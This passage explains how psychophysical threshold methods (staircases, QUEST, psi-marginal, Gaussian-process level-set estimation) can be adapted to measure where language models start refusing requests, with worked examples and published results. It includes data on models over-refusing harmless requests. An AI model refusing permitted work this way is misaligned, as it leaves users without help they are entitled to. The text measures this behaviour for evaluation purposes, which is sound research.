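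Finally, the staircase rule may select a level beyond the end of the ladder. *Effect of an auditory static distractor* (2025) reports excluding three staircases from one participant because repeated errors made the next speed negative. A refusal tester can repeat the end rung instead, but a run that stays there gives only a bound on the threshold. With Kimi K2.6, a staircase on the three protein-design tiers would stay on the lowest tier nearly all the time.

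### How biased are short runs?

A short staircase can give an average that is still close to its starting point. In *Psychophysical measurements in children*, Witton, Talcott and Henning (2017) ran 1,000 simulations per condition of listeners with a true threshold of 10. Each run started at 30 and used a two-in-a-row rule with small fixed steps of about 12%.

| Reversals | Average estimate, 12% steps | Average estimate, steps twice as large |
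|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.8 | 14.2 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 12.0 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 9.8 |

With 20 reversals, the staircase took 67 trials on average and still overestimated the threshold by 41%. The larger steps reduced this bias but made the estimates from 10 or 20 reversals slightly more variable. With 20 reversals and the smaller steps, a shallower curve raised the average estimate to 19.3, and a lapse rate of 10% raised it to 16.5.

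Refusal tests should usually be less biased than this. Witton and colleagues simulated a forced-choice test, in which a listener picks one of two sounds and a guess is right half the time. The simulated listener was wrong about 10% of the time even at the starting level, so runs collected reversals long before they reached the threshold. A model with low guess and lapse rates replies much more predictably far from its threshold. But if a model often refuses harmless requests, early reversals could mislead the search in the same way.

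Stray reversals can make a staircase less reliable than a short fixed test. *Olfactory Thresholds of the U.S. Population of Home-Dwelling Older Adults* simulated a 16-level staircase smell test scored on its last four reversals. The staircase's reliability was 0.41, lower than that of a fixed test with only six levels, because a few early mistakes could end the run far from the person's threshold. Refusal testers can guard against this by setting a minimum number of trials as well as reversals.

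Fixed steps can also shift the target. In simulations published in 1998, Miguel García-Pérez found that averaging reversals was unreliable under realistic conditions unless the up and down steps had a particular ratio, which depended on the rule. For the two-in-a-row rule in a forced-choice test, the step towards easier trials had to be about 1.8 times the step towards harder ones. These ratios don't carry over directly to refusals, which have no 50% guess rate.

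The birthday-joke ladder shows why large steps matter. On the steep curve, the 70.7% point is at rung 6.18. A staircase that moves down one rung after two refusals and up one after an answer has a long-run average of 6.26, counting each visit to a rung once. At 6.26, the model would refuse 79% of the time. An error of less than a tenth of a rung is harmless, but the tester shouldn't claim to have found the 70.7% point exactly.

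### Slope and error margins

A simple staircase reveals little about the slope because most of its queries fall near the threshold, where the model refuses about half the time whether the curve is steep or gentle. Levitt calculates that the best places to measure the slope of a normal curve are 1.57 standard deviations on either side of the midpoint. Queries one standard deviation on either side, where the model refuses 16% and 84% of the time, are a good compromise for measuring both threshold and slope.

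The transformed rules can put queries near those points. A tester could interleave a staircase that needs two refusals in a row to move down with one that needs two answers in a row to move up. On a logistic curve their targets are 1.76s apart, so if the staircases settle at rungs 43.0 and 37.5, s is about 3.1 and the threshold is about 40.3. Requiring four identical replies in a row gives a more precise estimate of the slope, but each move takes longer. When Levitt compared the two pairs of rules on five listeners, the four-reply pair had about 30% less error variance for the same number of trials.

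The reversals within one run also give a poor error margin. Neighbouring reversals are correlated, so dividing their spread by the square root of their number can be misleading. Dixon and Mood derived a confidence interval for their own estimate. In *dixonmood*, the documentation for a function in a statistics package, Oron warns that the estimate performs "very poorly" under small departures from ideal conditions and that the interval behaves even worse. The package omits the interval, and Oron recommends centered isotonic regression instead, a refinement of the never-falling fit used to check the order of the rungs.

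Levitt is more favourable to simple averages, citing simulations in which averaging the midpoints of runs beat maximum likelihood in experiments with fewer than 30 trials. Those results assume a roughly symmetric curve, which a refusal tester can't rely on, especially if g and l differ. It is better to save every trial and fit a curve to all of them, using the average as a check.

Another option is to run several independent staircases and calculate the margin of error from the spread of their results. If four runs end at 38.2, 39.5, 41.1 and 42.0, the mean is 40.2 and the 95% margin is about 2.7 rungs. This margin doesn't include any bias that the runs share. Witton and colleagues also note that one long staircase is generally better than the average of two short ones.

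A staircase can also miss unusual behavior away from the threshold. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested whether models would reject physically impossible engineering problems. In one set of steel-beam problems with closely spaced loads, Claude Fable 5.1 rejected none of the six beams loaded 0.03% beyond collapse and all six loaded 0.1% beyond it. A staircase on those problems would have found this switch quickly, but the model also accepted some larger violations in other sets, so the switch was not a general threshold.

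More complicated methods can improve only a limited amount on a good staircase when estimating a single threshold on a well-behaved ladder. Levitt estimates that the staircase's precision is within about 30% of what the same number of trials would give if they were all exactly at the target. More complicated methods could help more when a test has to estimate several things at once.

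## How do Bayesian methods choose the next request?

Bayesian methods assign a probability to each refusal curve the model might have, update those probabilities after each reply, and pick the request that should reduce the remaining uncertainty most. Each choice therefore draws on every reply so far. A fixed-step staircase uses only the latest replies, so a stray refusal after thirty replies moves it down as far as one at the start. Probabilistic bisection also keeps running weights, but it treats replies as equally reliable on every rung, whereas Bayesian methods use the psychometric function to determine how much each reply counts.

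### The loop

1. List the candidate curves. A grid might combine 60 thresholds, from just below the bottom rung to just above the top one, with 12 scales. Give each of the 720 pairs a prior probability.
2. For each rung, work out the refusal rate under every candidate curve, and average these rates using the current probabilities.
3. For each rung, work out how far the entropy of the grid should fall, on average, after one reply from that rung.
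4. Send a request from the rung with the largest expected fall, and label the reply.
5. Multiply each curve's probability by the probability it gave to the actual reply, then rescale so that they sum to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
6. Stop when the 95% interval for the threshold is narrower than a chosen width, or when the queries run out. Otherwise return to step 2.

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. If curve i has probability wᵢ, the entropy is −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ bits, which is 0 when one curve has all the probability. The expected fall from a query at rung x is

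gain(x) = h(p̄(x)) − Σ wᵢ h(pᵢ(x))

Here pᵢ(x) is the refusal rate under curve i, p̄(x) is the weighted average of those rates, and h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty in a single reply. The first term is large when the reply is hard to predict. The second is large when the reply would be hard to predict even if the curve were known. The best request is therefore one where some candidate curves give a refusal rate near 0 and others give one near 1.

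This rule plans only one reply ahead. *Comparison of methods for quick estimation of psychometric thresholds* (Chopin, Szinte and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which planning two replies ahead did no better. The tester doesn't have to wait for each reply before sending the next request. Tanner, Hill and colleagues (2005) found that choosing trials in blocks did no harm when a run had enough of them, so a tester could send five or ten requests in parallel and then update.

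### One update on a small grid

Suppose a tester of the birthday jokes allows only three thresholds, at rungs 4, 6 and 8, and two scales, 0.5 and 2 rungs, with no guesses or lapses. The six curves start out equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits. The expected falls are:

| Rung | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected fall in bits | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

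Rung 6 is the best choice by a small margin. The tester sends a joke from that rung, and the model refuses.

| Threshold | Scale | Prior | Refusal rate at rung 6 | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 98.2% | 0.164 | 32.7% |
| 4 | 2 | 16.7% | 73.1% | 0.122 | 24.4% |
| 6 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 0.083 | 16.7% |
| 6 | 2 | 16.7% | 50.0% | 0.083 | 16.7% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16.7% | 1.8% | 0.003 | 0.6% |
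| 8 | 2 | 16.7% | 26.9% | 0.045 | 9.0% |

The products sum to 0.5, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. A threshold at rung 4 now has a 57% probability, rung 6 has 33% and rung 8 has 10%. The steep curve with its threshold at rung 8 is almost ruled out, but the gentle curve with the same threshold remains plausible, because on a gentle curve a refusal two rungs below the threshold is not unusual. This reply alone doesn't favour a steep or a gentle curve, so the two scales are still equally likely.

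The entropy is now 2.24 bits. Repeating the calculation with the new probabilities puts the next query at rung 5, which is expected to lower the entropy by 0.28 bits.

### From QUEST to QUEST+

Andrew Watson and Denis Pelli published QUEST, the first widely used method of this kind, in 1983 for vision tests. It fixes the slope in advance and estimates only the threshold. King-Smith, Grigsby and colleagues list its assumptions in *Efficient and Unbiased Modifications of the QUEST Threshold Method* (1994): the curve always has the same shape, the threshold does not change during the test, and the replies are independent.

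QUEST places each trial at the most probable threshold. In simulations of up to 20 trials, King-Smith and colleagues found that using the median of the posterior worked better, and using the mean worked better still. They called the version that uses the mean ZEST. Choosing the trial expected to leave the smallest posterior variance worked slightly better than ZEST but was more complicated.

In 1999, Leonid Kontsevich and Christopher Tyler published the psi method, which added the slope to the grid and chose trials by expected entropy, as in the loop above. A typical grid is small by modern standards. The version in *Performance metrics for an application-driven selection and optimization of psychophysical sampling procedures* has 79 thresholds and 12 slopes, and sets the lapse rate to zero.

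Fixing the lapse rate at zero is risky, but adding it to the psi grid causes a different problem. The entropy then includes uncertainty about lapses, so the method uses queries at the top of the ladder to estimate a number that the tester may not care about. Prins describes a remedy from 2013, the psi-marginal method, in *The Psychometric Function and the Lapse Rate*. It keeps the lapse rate in the grid but sums over it before calculating the entropy, so only uncertainty about the threshold and slope counts. The method still sends a request from the top rung when that is the best way to estimate the threshold or slope. Palamedes Toolbox's *Psi or Psi-marginal adaptive method*, a free implementation, lets the tester treat each of the four parameters as a target, a nuisance or a fixed value.

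A tester who wants only the threshold can sum over the possible slopes as well. When Prins did this in simulations, the threshold estimates became more precise and the slope estimates less precise. On the small grid above, only 0.27 of the 0.34 bits expected from rung 6 are about the threshold. Rung 6 is still the best first query there, but on larger grids, targeting the threshold alone can lead to a different choice.

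*QUEST+* (Watson, 2017) extended the approach to any number of stimulus dimensions, parameters and outcomes. Allowing more than two outcomes is useful for refusals, because replies can be full answers, partial answers or refusals. Suppose half the replies at rung 5 withhold something, half the replies at rung 7 are full refusals, and both curves are logistic with s = 1. At rung 6 the model would answer fully 27% of the time, partially 46% and not at all 27%. Every reply then helps to estimate both thresholds, and the method can choose rungs that are informative about both. A test that records only refusals doesn't distinguish full answers from partial ones.

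### Learning the selection rule in advance

All these methods recalculate the expected gains after every reply. *ALINE* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) moved most of that work to a training stage by training a neural network on simulated experiments, each with a randomly drawn curve. The network chose the queries and estimated the parameters, and it was rewarded for increasing the probability it gave to the true values. Because training rewarded whole runs, the network could learn to choose queries that improve the estimates several replies later.

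Huang and colleagues compared ALINE with QUEST+ and psi-marginal in simulated tests of 30 trials. When the goal was to estimate the threshold and slope, all three were about equally accurate. When the goal was to estimate the guess and lapse rates, ALINE and psi-marginal were much more accurate than QUEST+, which chose its queries to estimate all four parameters at once. ALINE had learned to query the extremes, where a surprising reply is almost certainly a guess or a lapse. Psi-marginal achieved the same gain without training, so the gain seems to come from targeting the right parameters rather than from learning the policy.

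For a single refusal threshold, a grid is a better choice than ALINE. ALINE's clear advantage is speed, as it took 0.002 seconds to choose a query, compared with 0.02 for psi-marginal and 0.07 for QUEST+. That difference hardly matters in a refusal test because the language model usually takes far longer to reply. Training ALINE takes about 20 hours, and a tester who wants a different prior has to train it again. The simulations also drew the true curves from the prior used in training, so they don't show what happens when a real model doesn't match that prior.

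### The limit on savings

No selection rule can make a single reply carry more than a certain amount of information about the threshold. For a logistic curve without guesses or lapses, let y be 1 for a refusal and 0 for an answer, and let p be the refusal rate at the rung. The log-likelihood of one reply is

y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

Its derivative with respect to the threshold a is −(y − p)/s. The variance of that derivative is the Fisher information, the standard measure of how much a reply tells us about a:

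I(a) = p(1 − p)/s²

This is greatest at p = ½, where it is 1/(4s²). Information adds up over independent replies, so n replies carry at most n/(4s²). By the Cramér–Rao bound, the standard error of an unbiased estimate can't be smaller than one over the square root of the information:

SE ≥ 2s/√n

With s = 1 rung, 40 ideal trials give a standard error of 0.32 rungs and a 95% interval about 1.2 rungs wide. Halving that width takes 160 trials. An interval of width w needs at least 61(s/w)² trials, so the tester can roughly estimate the number needed before starting. If s is 2 rungs and the tester wants an interval one rung wide, the minimum is about 246 trials with any method.

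Reaching the bound would require placing every request exactly at the threshold, which the tester doesn't yet know. By Levitt's estimate, this would save only about a quarter of the queries that a settled staircase uses. Bayesian methods can gain more by approaching the threshold in fewer steps, estimating the slope from the same replies, and using information from outside the run.

In simulations by Chopin and colleagues with 120 trials, psi-marginal was 3.6 times as precise as a fixed set of nine levels. The gain looks large partly because those levels covered a 3,000-fold range of stimulus intensities, so most of the trials were far from any one threshold. They acknowledge that an ordinary experiment would concentrate its levels more. They did not simulate staircases, so we can't tell from their results how much better these methods are than a staircase.

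### Why the slope needs different queries

Like a simple staircase, a Bayesian method that queries only near the threshold learns little about the slope. The information that a reply carries about the scale s is

I(s) = p(1 − p) · ((x − a)/s)²/s²

This information is zero at x = a, where the squared distance is zero. It also falls far from the threshold, because p(1 − p) shrinks faster than the squared distance grows. It is highest at rungs about 2.4s on either side of the threshold, where the model refuses 8% and 92% of the time. A query at either rung carries only 31% as much information about the threshold as a query at the midpoint.

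Shen and Richards (2012), in *A maximum-likelihood procedure for estimating psychometric functions*, found the same pattern for curves with lapses. They identified four useful query points: one for the threshold, one on each side of it for the slope, and the strongest available stimulus for the lapse rate. The slope can take many more trials to estimate than the threshold. *Efficient Adaptive Sampling of the Psychometric Function by Maximizing Information Gain* reports about 30 trials for a threshold and about 500 for a comparably accurate slope.

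Most refusal testers don't need the slope to that accuracy, but they need a rough value because the standard error of the threshold is proportional to s. A tester who assumes half the true scale will report an interval about half as wide as it should be.

### What goes wrong when the assumptions are wrong

*Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* warns that a wrongly fixed slope can also bias the threshold estimate. If the tester has to fix the slope, a gentle one is usually safer. When Chopin and colleagues simulated ZEST, they got less bias by doubling the average scale that earlier researchers had measured in 71 people than by using that average unchanged.

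Setting the lapse rate to zero is more dangerous. Suppose a model's threshold is at rung 6 and its curve is steep (s = 0.2), but a lapse or a judge's mistake leads to one request at rung 10 being recorded as answered. If the grid allows no lapses, the true curve gives that result a probability of about two in a billion, while a gentle curve with the same threshold (s = 2) gives it 12%. This one result shifts the odds in favour of the gentle curve by a factor of nearly 60 million. Even at rungs 5 and 7, which distinguish the two curves best, each expected reply shifts the odds back by a factor of only about 1.6, so cancelling the error takes about 40 more queries, as many as a whole test might use. If the grid instead assumes a lapse rate of 4%, the odd result shifts the odds by a factor of only about 4.

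Adding a free lapse rate after the test doesn't fix this. Prins found that the bias in the threshold and slope persisted and could get worse, because an ordinary psi run has little data from the ends of the curve. It is better to include g and l from the start as nuisance parameters. A tester with many topics can also fit the topics jointly. *Bayesian Method for Repeated Threshold Estimation* describes a version of this for learning experiments, in which the lapse rate is estimated from all the data, so each threshold needs only a short segment. For refusals, 50 topics could share one pair of rates, provided the judge makes mistakes about equally often on all of them.

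The worst failures in simulations by Chopin and colleagues came from curves that rise and then fall. Their example was depth perception, which fails when the images in the two eyes differ too little or too much. They ran 2,000 simulated tests for each threshold and method. When the methods assumed a curve that never falls, the median bias was above 4,000%.

The estimates were often at or above the ceiling of 1,300 arcseconds, the level at which the study counts a person as unable to see depth. For someone with a true threshold of 20 arcseconds, an estimate at the ceiling is an error of 6,400%. So the methods often classified people with normal depth perception as having none.

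All the Bayesian methods in those simulations began with 12 preset trials ranging from strong to weak stimuli. Spreading out the first queries therefore offers little protection if none of the candidate curves can fall. When Chopin and colleagues added a parameter for the fall, the median bias dropped below 5% for every method. When the true curve never fell, the extra parameter did not measurably worsen psi-marginal's results at 120 trials.

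Refusal rates can also fall as requests move up the ladder. GPT-5.4 Mini refused dual-use protein prompts more often than openly harmful ones, so a ladder that ranked the openly harmful prompts higher would produce a falling curve. A Bayesian search that assumes a rising curve could treat the model's answers to the top requests as lapses, or put the threshold far too high. The order check should be run before the search, and if it shows a dip that better items can't remove, the grid should include falling curves.

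A model might also refuse at random on every rung, in which case it has no threshold. With the more flexible curves, psi reported a measurable threshold for more than a fifth of simulated people who answered at random. Psi-marginal did so about 4% of the time after 60 trials and 0.15% after 120. Those simulations used a task in which guessing is right half the time, so the percentages won't apply to refusals, but it is easy to check how often a particular setup makes this error by testing it on a simulated model that refuses at random.

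### Borrowing a prior from an earlier version

A flat prior makes the method search the whole ladder each time, even though testers usually have some idea of where the threshold lies. King-Smith and colleagues built a prior from 18,944 thresholds measured on the same equipment. It fell steeply on the low side and had a long tail on the high side, so a standard bell curve would not have fit it. Someone testing a new version of a language model could likewise build a prior from the thresholds of earlier versions.

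If we treat the posterior as roughly normal, such a prior with standard deviation τ adds 1/τ² units of information, as much as 4s²/τ² ideal replies. With s = 1 and τ = 0.5, the prior is worth 16 ideal replies. Adding it to 40 real ones reduces the standard error from 0.32 to 0.27 rungs.

Suppose that retraining has moved the threshold by 3 rungs. The prior has 4 units of information and the 40 replies have at most 10, so the prior pulls the estimate about 4/14 of the way back to the old value. The tester would report a shift of 2.1 rungs, which is wrong by nearly 0.9 rungs, with a 95% interval that extends only 0.5 rungs either way. A prior from the old version always pulls a comparison between versions towards "no change", which is a particular problem because testers often run the test to make that comparison.

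The threshold can shift a lot between model versions. On the protein-design prompts, it moved from above the benign tier to below it between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

The tester can guard against a changed threshold by mixing the old information with a flat prior. For example, an informed part centered on the old threshold, with τ = 0.5, could get 80% of the weight, and the other 20% could be spread evenly over ten rungs. Three rungs from the old threshold, the informed part has a density of about one in a hundred million per rung, while the flat part has 0.02. Once replies start to contradict the old threshold, almost all the weight shifts to the flat part. If the threshold hasn't moved, the tester loses very little by including the flat part.

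It also makes sense to trust some borrowed estimates more than others. The judge's error rates probably change less between models than the threshold does, though a new style of refusal could change them too. For a headline comparison between two versions, a flat prior on the threshold for both is safer.

### Adding a second dimension

Severity is often only one of the things a tester wants to vary. Specificity, meaning how much usable detail the request asks for, is another. For the birthday jokes, it could run from 0, a hint about what to tease the friend about, to 3, a finished script. A simple model lets the threshold for severity change steadily with specificity y:

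P(refuse | x, y) = F((x − a₀ + by)/s)

With a₀ = 8 and b = 1, the model refuses half the hints at rung 8 and half the finished scripts at rung 5. QUEST+ can estimate a₀, b and s together, choosing both the rung and the specificity of each request.

Assuming that the thresholds lie on a straight line reduces the number of queries needed. Four separate searches with 40 queries each would take 160. If the assumption is right, 40 queries at each end, or 80 in total, give the same precision there and at least the same precision for the thresholds in between. But if the model treats hints and outlines alike and becomes stricter only for finished scripts, the line will be wrong in the middle, and the data from the ends won't show the error.

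### Gaussian processes and level sets

A Gaussian process assumes only that similar requests have similar refusal rates, so it doesn't require a formula for the boundary. Each point on the map of severity and specificity has a hidden score f, and the language model refuses with probability Φ(f), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Before any replies are observed, the scores are jointly normal, and the correlation between two scores falls as their points get further apart. A refusal at one point therefore raises the expected score nearby and barely changes it far away.

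After some replies, every point has an estimated score μ and an uncertainty σ. The tester wants to know where the refusal rate is below one half, which is where f is below 0. The probability that a given point is in that region is

π = Φ(−μ/σ)

For example, a point with μ = 0.5 and σ = 1 has a 31% chance of being below the threshold. Finding the whole region is called level-set estimation. The region's edge is the refusal threshold, which appears as a line on the map. For a target rate other than one half, z of the target rate replaces 0.

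One way to choose the next request is the "straddle" rule, which picks the point with the highest value of 1.96σ − |μ|. This favours points that are close to the estimated boundary (small |μ|) or very uncertain (large σ). For example, a point near the boundary with μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.3 scores 0.49, while a corner of the map with μ = 1 and σ = 1 scores 0.96, so the rule picks the corner. Gaussian processes are usually most uncertain at the edges, where points have neighbours on only one side, so the straddle rule tends to query there too often.

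Look-ahead rules calculate how the map would change after a refusal and after an answer. These calculations used to be impractical for yes-or-no replies. Letham, Guan and colleagues (2022), in *Look-Ahead Acquisition Functions for Bernoulli Level Set Estimation*, derived exact formulas for π after each possible reply, which made them fast. They compared two kinds of rule:

- Local rules consider how much the query would settle the status of the queried point itself.
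- Global rules add up the effect over 500 points spread across the whole map. One version minimises the total entropy of π, which is the rule from the start of this section applied to a region instead of a curve. Another looks for the query that should change the estimated size of the region most.

Letham and colleagues tested these rules on three artificial problems with two, six and eight dimensions, running each rule 280 times. In two dimensions, every rule designed for level sets beat a baseline that spreads queries evenly and ignores the replies. The straddle rule and the local entropy rule were among the best.

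The local entropy rule did much worse than the baseline in six and eight dimensions, and the straddle rule did much worse than the baseline in eight. The global entropy and region-size rules did well on all three problems. The local entropy rule put 99% of its queries within 5% of an edge in the six-dimensional problem. If queries were spread evenly, 47% would fall there, since a point avoids all the edges with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. The global entropy rule put 80% of its queries near an edge, and the region-size rule put 55% there.

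Spreading the first 250 of 750 queries evenly helped the local entropy rule considerably, but it still did worse than the baseline. In the larger problems, so did rules for learning the whole surface, including parts far from the boundary. QUEST+ had the same problem in the ALINE comparison, where it used queries on parameters that weren't the target.

Letham and colleagues also tested the rules on more realistic data. One member of the team answered 1,000 trials of a visual task, and the team fitted a six-dimensional surface to the answers and used it to simulate further replies. The global rules again did best, while the straddle and local rules did no better than spreading the trials evenly.

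These results suggest that the straddle rule is good enough for mapping refusals by severity and specificity, provided the tester watches for too many queries at the edges. A refusal map should also be easier to learn than most of the surfaces in the study, because refusal rates can range from 0% to 100%. In two of the three artificial problems, guessing was right half the time, so success rates ranged only from 50% to 100%. A plain Gaussian process doesn't assume that refusals rise with severity, so it can represent a reversal, but it needs extra queries to learn the ordering that is built into a psychometric function.

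### How cost grows with dimension

Each added parameter multiplies the computation a grid requires. Ten values for each of four parameters make 10,000 curves, and eight parameters make 100 million. The number of possible requests grows in the same way, and the method has to combine every request with every curve. *Bayesian adaptive estimation of high-dimensional psychometric functions* puts the practical limit for QUEST+ at about four dimensions and proposes tracking a sample of plausible curves instead of a full grid. Gaussian processes avoid the parameter grid. In simulations by Letham and colleagues, even the global rules generally took less than a second to choose a query.

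The number of queries is harder to reduce. With one dimension the threshold is a point, with two it is a line, and with six it is a five-dimensional surface. Suppose a tester needs three readings along each dimension after the first, at 40 queries each. Two dimensions then take 120 queries, four take 1,080 and six take 9,720. A smooth boundary needs far fewer, because each reading also helps estimate the threshold nearby, but Letham and colleagues still used 750 queries in their larger problems. Most refusal testers would do better to vary only the one or two properties they care about most and hold the rest fixed.

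## What have adaptive methods achieved on language models?

One search of arXiv found no study that runs a staircase, QUEST or the psi method on a language model's refusals and compares it with a fixed grid. The search may have missed some, but for now the evidence that these methods save queries on refusals is indirect. Gondil measured refusal with fixed sets of requests, as did Zhang and colleagues. McKenzie and colleagues ran probabilistic bisection on language models, but they used it to calibrate steering strength. The most relevant results come from studies that choose prompts adaptively to measure something close to a refusal threshold.

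### A threshold for harmless requests

The adaptive method that comes closest to estimating a refusal threshold is Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) introduced in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. It searches for items that a model passes about half the time and uses them to place the model on a difficulty scale. They tested it on over-refusal, refusal of harmful requests, following detailed instructions and resisting a user's false claims. For over-refusal, a pass is a helpful answer to a harmless request, so a model's position on the scale is a kind of refusal threshold.

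To build the scale, Wang and colleagues took 1,500 harmless requests, mostly from public over-refusal tests, and 52 features that can make a harmless request look suspicious. For example, a question about removing a tick from a dog might become strangely urgent. A language model combined requests with up to three of these features to make 500 items, and nine open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters answered each item up to 40 times. The researchers kept the 299 items that at least one model passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and fitted the Rasch model to the results.

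An adaptive stopping rule reduced the number of queries somewhat by ending trials early on uninformative items. Each model first answered an item 14 times, and the other 26 trials ran only if at least one model had given mixed results. A model that passes an item 20% of the time has a 4.4% chance (0.8¹⁴) of failing all 14. For over-refusal, the rule cut the number of replies by about 11%, to roughly 160,000.

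A new model then takes an adaptive test that starts with five items spread across the scale, each answered 40 times. After that, the test repeatedly picks the unused item whose difficulty is closest to the current estimate of the model's position, collects 40 replies to it and updates the estimate. It stops when the estimate has moved by less than 0.02 three times in a row, or after 50 to 55 items.

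Wang and colleagues simulated this test on stored replies from five models that were not used to build the scale. The table compares the results with estimates from all 299 items. Positions are in log-odds, and a higher number means less over-refusal.

| Model | All 299 items | Adaptive test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +0.46 | +0.60 | 0.14 |
| phi-4 | −0.25 | +0.08 | 0.33 |
| granite-4.1-8b | −0.54 | −0.56 | 0.02 |
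| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −1.18 | −1.41 | 0.23 |
| Falcon-H1R-7B | −2.20 | −1.81 | 0.39 |

The adaptive test put the five models in the right order. It used at most 2,200 replies per model, at least 81.6% fewer than the 11,960 in the full set. Wang and colleagues don't report the exact number. The loss of accuracy was moderate. Phi-4's gap of 0.33 corresponds to about 8 percentage points in refusal rate at the midpoint of the scale.

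Calibrating the scale took 160,000 replies. If the alternative is to send all 299 items 40 times to each new model, the adaptive test saves that many replies only after about 14 to 17 models. Wang and colleagues did not compare the adaptive test with an evenly spread choice of the same number of items, so we can't tell how much of the saving comes from choosing items well and how much from using fewer of them.

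### Searching for new items near the threshold

Falcon was outside the range of the nine reference models, which ran from −1.27 to +0.81. For such cases, Wang and colleagues have a second procedure that writes new items near the model's own threshold. In each round it picks a request, a number of suspicious features and the features themselves, and estimates the pass rate p of the resulting item. The reward for that choice is

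r = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|

The reward is 1 when the model passes half the time, 0.5 when it passes 25% or 75% of the time, and 0 when it always passes or always fails. Choices that earned high rewards become more likely in later rounds. If an item is too easy, the search shifts towards adding more features, and if it is too hard, towards adding fewer. This adjustment works much like a staircase, but the search also learns which requests and features tend to produce items near the threshold.

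The search worked reasonably well when Wang and colleagues tested it on the nine reference models. They estimated each new item's difficulty from the other eight models' replies. These estimates implied an average pass rate of 55% for the targeted model. Models that over-refused less also received harder items, with a rank correlation of 0.92.

However, this takes many replies to measure one threshold. Finding 50 items takes at least 2,000 replies from the target model, and the limit of 1,000 rounds allows up to 40,000. The nine reference models must then answer each new item 40 times to put it on the scale, which takes another 18,000 replies. For Falcon, the new items moved the adaptive estimate from −1.81 to −2.34, much closer to the −2.20 from the full set. But the full set would have taken only 11,960 replies, fewer than the extension.

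### Too many repeats of each item

The adaptive estimates would probably have been better with more items and fewer repeats. Wang and colleagues hid a tenth of the reference results for over-refusal and predicted them from the Rasch fit. The predicted pass rates were off by about 22 percentage points, while sampling noise in 40 replies explains at most 8. Fits with a separate slope for each item did slightly worse, at 24 points. So the hardest harmless requests differ from one language model to another, as do the hardest protein-design prompts.

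An error of this size is roughly what we would see if each model's log-odds on each item differed from the Rasch prediction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The sampling variance of the log-odds from N replies is about 4/N near the threshold. If the test uses k items, the standard error of the model's position is then roughly

SE = √((1 + 4/N)/k)

The standard error is 0.23 with 40 replies to each of 20 items (800 in total) and 0.22 with one reply to each of 100 items. Repeating an item makes its result more precise but can't reduce the disagreement between the item and the scale. The four models within the reference range had an average gap of 0.18, about what this formula predicts for a test of 20 items.

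Sending each item many times also removes most of the benefit of choosing items well. After one reply, the variance is about 12 for an item that the model passes 90% of the time and about 5 for an item at the threshold. After 40 replies, the variances are about 1.3 and 1.1. Forty trials per item make sense for building the scale, because they separate random replies from genuine disagreement. A tester placing a new model on the scale would do better to send each item once or twice.

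### Spending queries on uncertain prompts

Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, ask a different question: on how many prompts in a benchmark does a model behave as desired more than, say, 95% of the time? Each prompt has its own unknown rate θ. If the prior for θ is a Beta(α, β) distribution and the model refuses r times in n replies, the posterior is

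Beta(α + r, β + n − r)

If γ is the posterior probability that a prompt's θ is below the cutoff, that prompt adds γ(1 − γ) to the variance of the count. The method next queries the model with the prompt for which another query should reduce the total variance most.

Suppose the cutoff is 80% and the prior is uniform. For a prompt that the model has refused in all five tries, γ is 0.8⁶, or 0.26, so it adds 0.19 to the variance. A prompt that the model has answered in all five tries is almost certainly below the cutoff and adds almost nothing, so the method queries the first prompt next. The greedy version predicts the next reply from the mean of each posterior, while the Thompson version uses a random draw from it, which adds some exploration. Greedy did slightly better in most of the tests.

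Kher and colleagues compared both versions with a round-robin, which cycles through the prompts in order. They replayed stored replies 1,000 times per benchmark. Greedy needed 43 to 44% fewer replies than the round-robin to reach the same accuracy on two benchmarks for AI agents, one of household tasks in a simulated home and one of questions that need a web search. On the web questions, it took about 8 replies per question instead of 14.

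Accuracy here means closeness to the posterior from all the stored replies. When Kher and colleagues instead compared the estimates with the observed count of prompts above the cutoff, greedy's advantage on the agent benchmarks nearly disappeared. After ten replies per prompt, round-robin's error was 11% larger than greedy's on the web questions and 2% larger on the household tasks, whereas under the main measure it was more than three times as large. They reasonably point out that 20 stored replies per prompt make the observed count noisy. Still, greedy needs fewer replies only to reach the answer a longer run would give, and the agent results are weak evidence that it estimates the true rates more accurately.

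### Why near-unanimous refusal removes the gain

Kher and colleagues also tested GPT-4o mini on 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench, a public refusal benchmark. The table shows how much of round-robin's budget the greedy method saved in matching the accuracy round-robin reached after 50 replies per prompt.

| Cutoff for the refusal rate | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
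| Replies saved | 84% | 72% | 70% | 54% | never reached | 0% |

The model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time. If a model refuses a prompt in all n trials, then under a uniform prior the probability that its true refusal rate is below a cutoff ν is νⁿ⁺¹. To bring that probability under 5%, the tester needs 58 refusals in a row at a cutoff of 95%, but only 13 at a cutoff of 80%.

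At the strict cutoff, 95 prompts need 58 replies each, or 5,510 in total, which exceeds the budget of 5,000. Nearly every prompt needs more data, so the order of queries makes little difference. At the 80% cutoff, the same prompts need only about 1,235 replies. The greedy method can then focus on the few prompts whose status is still uncertain, while round-robin keeps sending 95% of its queries to prompts already settled.

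Simulations by Kher and colleagues show the same pattern. With a cutoff of 95%, adaptive selection had no benefit when the model refused all 100 prompts almost every time. The benefit was clear when the model refused half of the prompts almost every time and the other half 75% of the time. It was small when the model refused 95 prompts almost every time and the other five 93% of the time.

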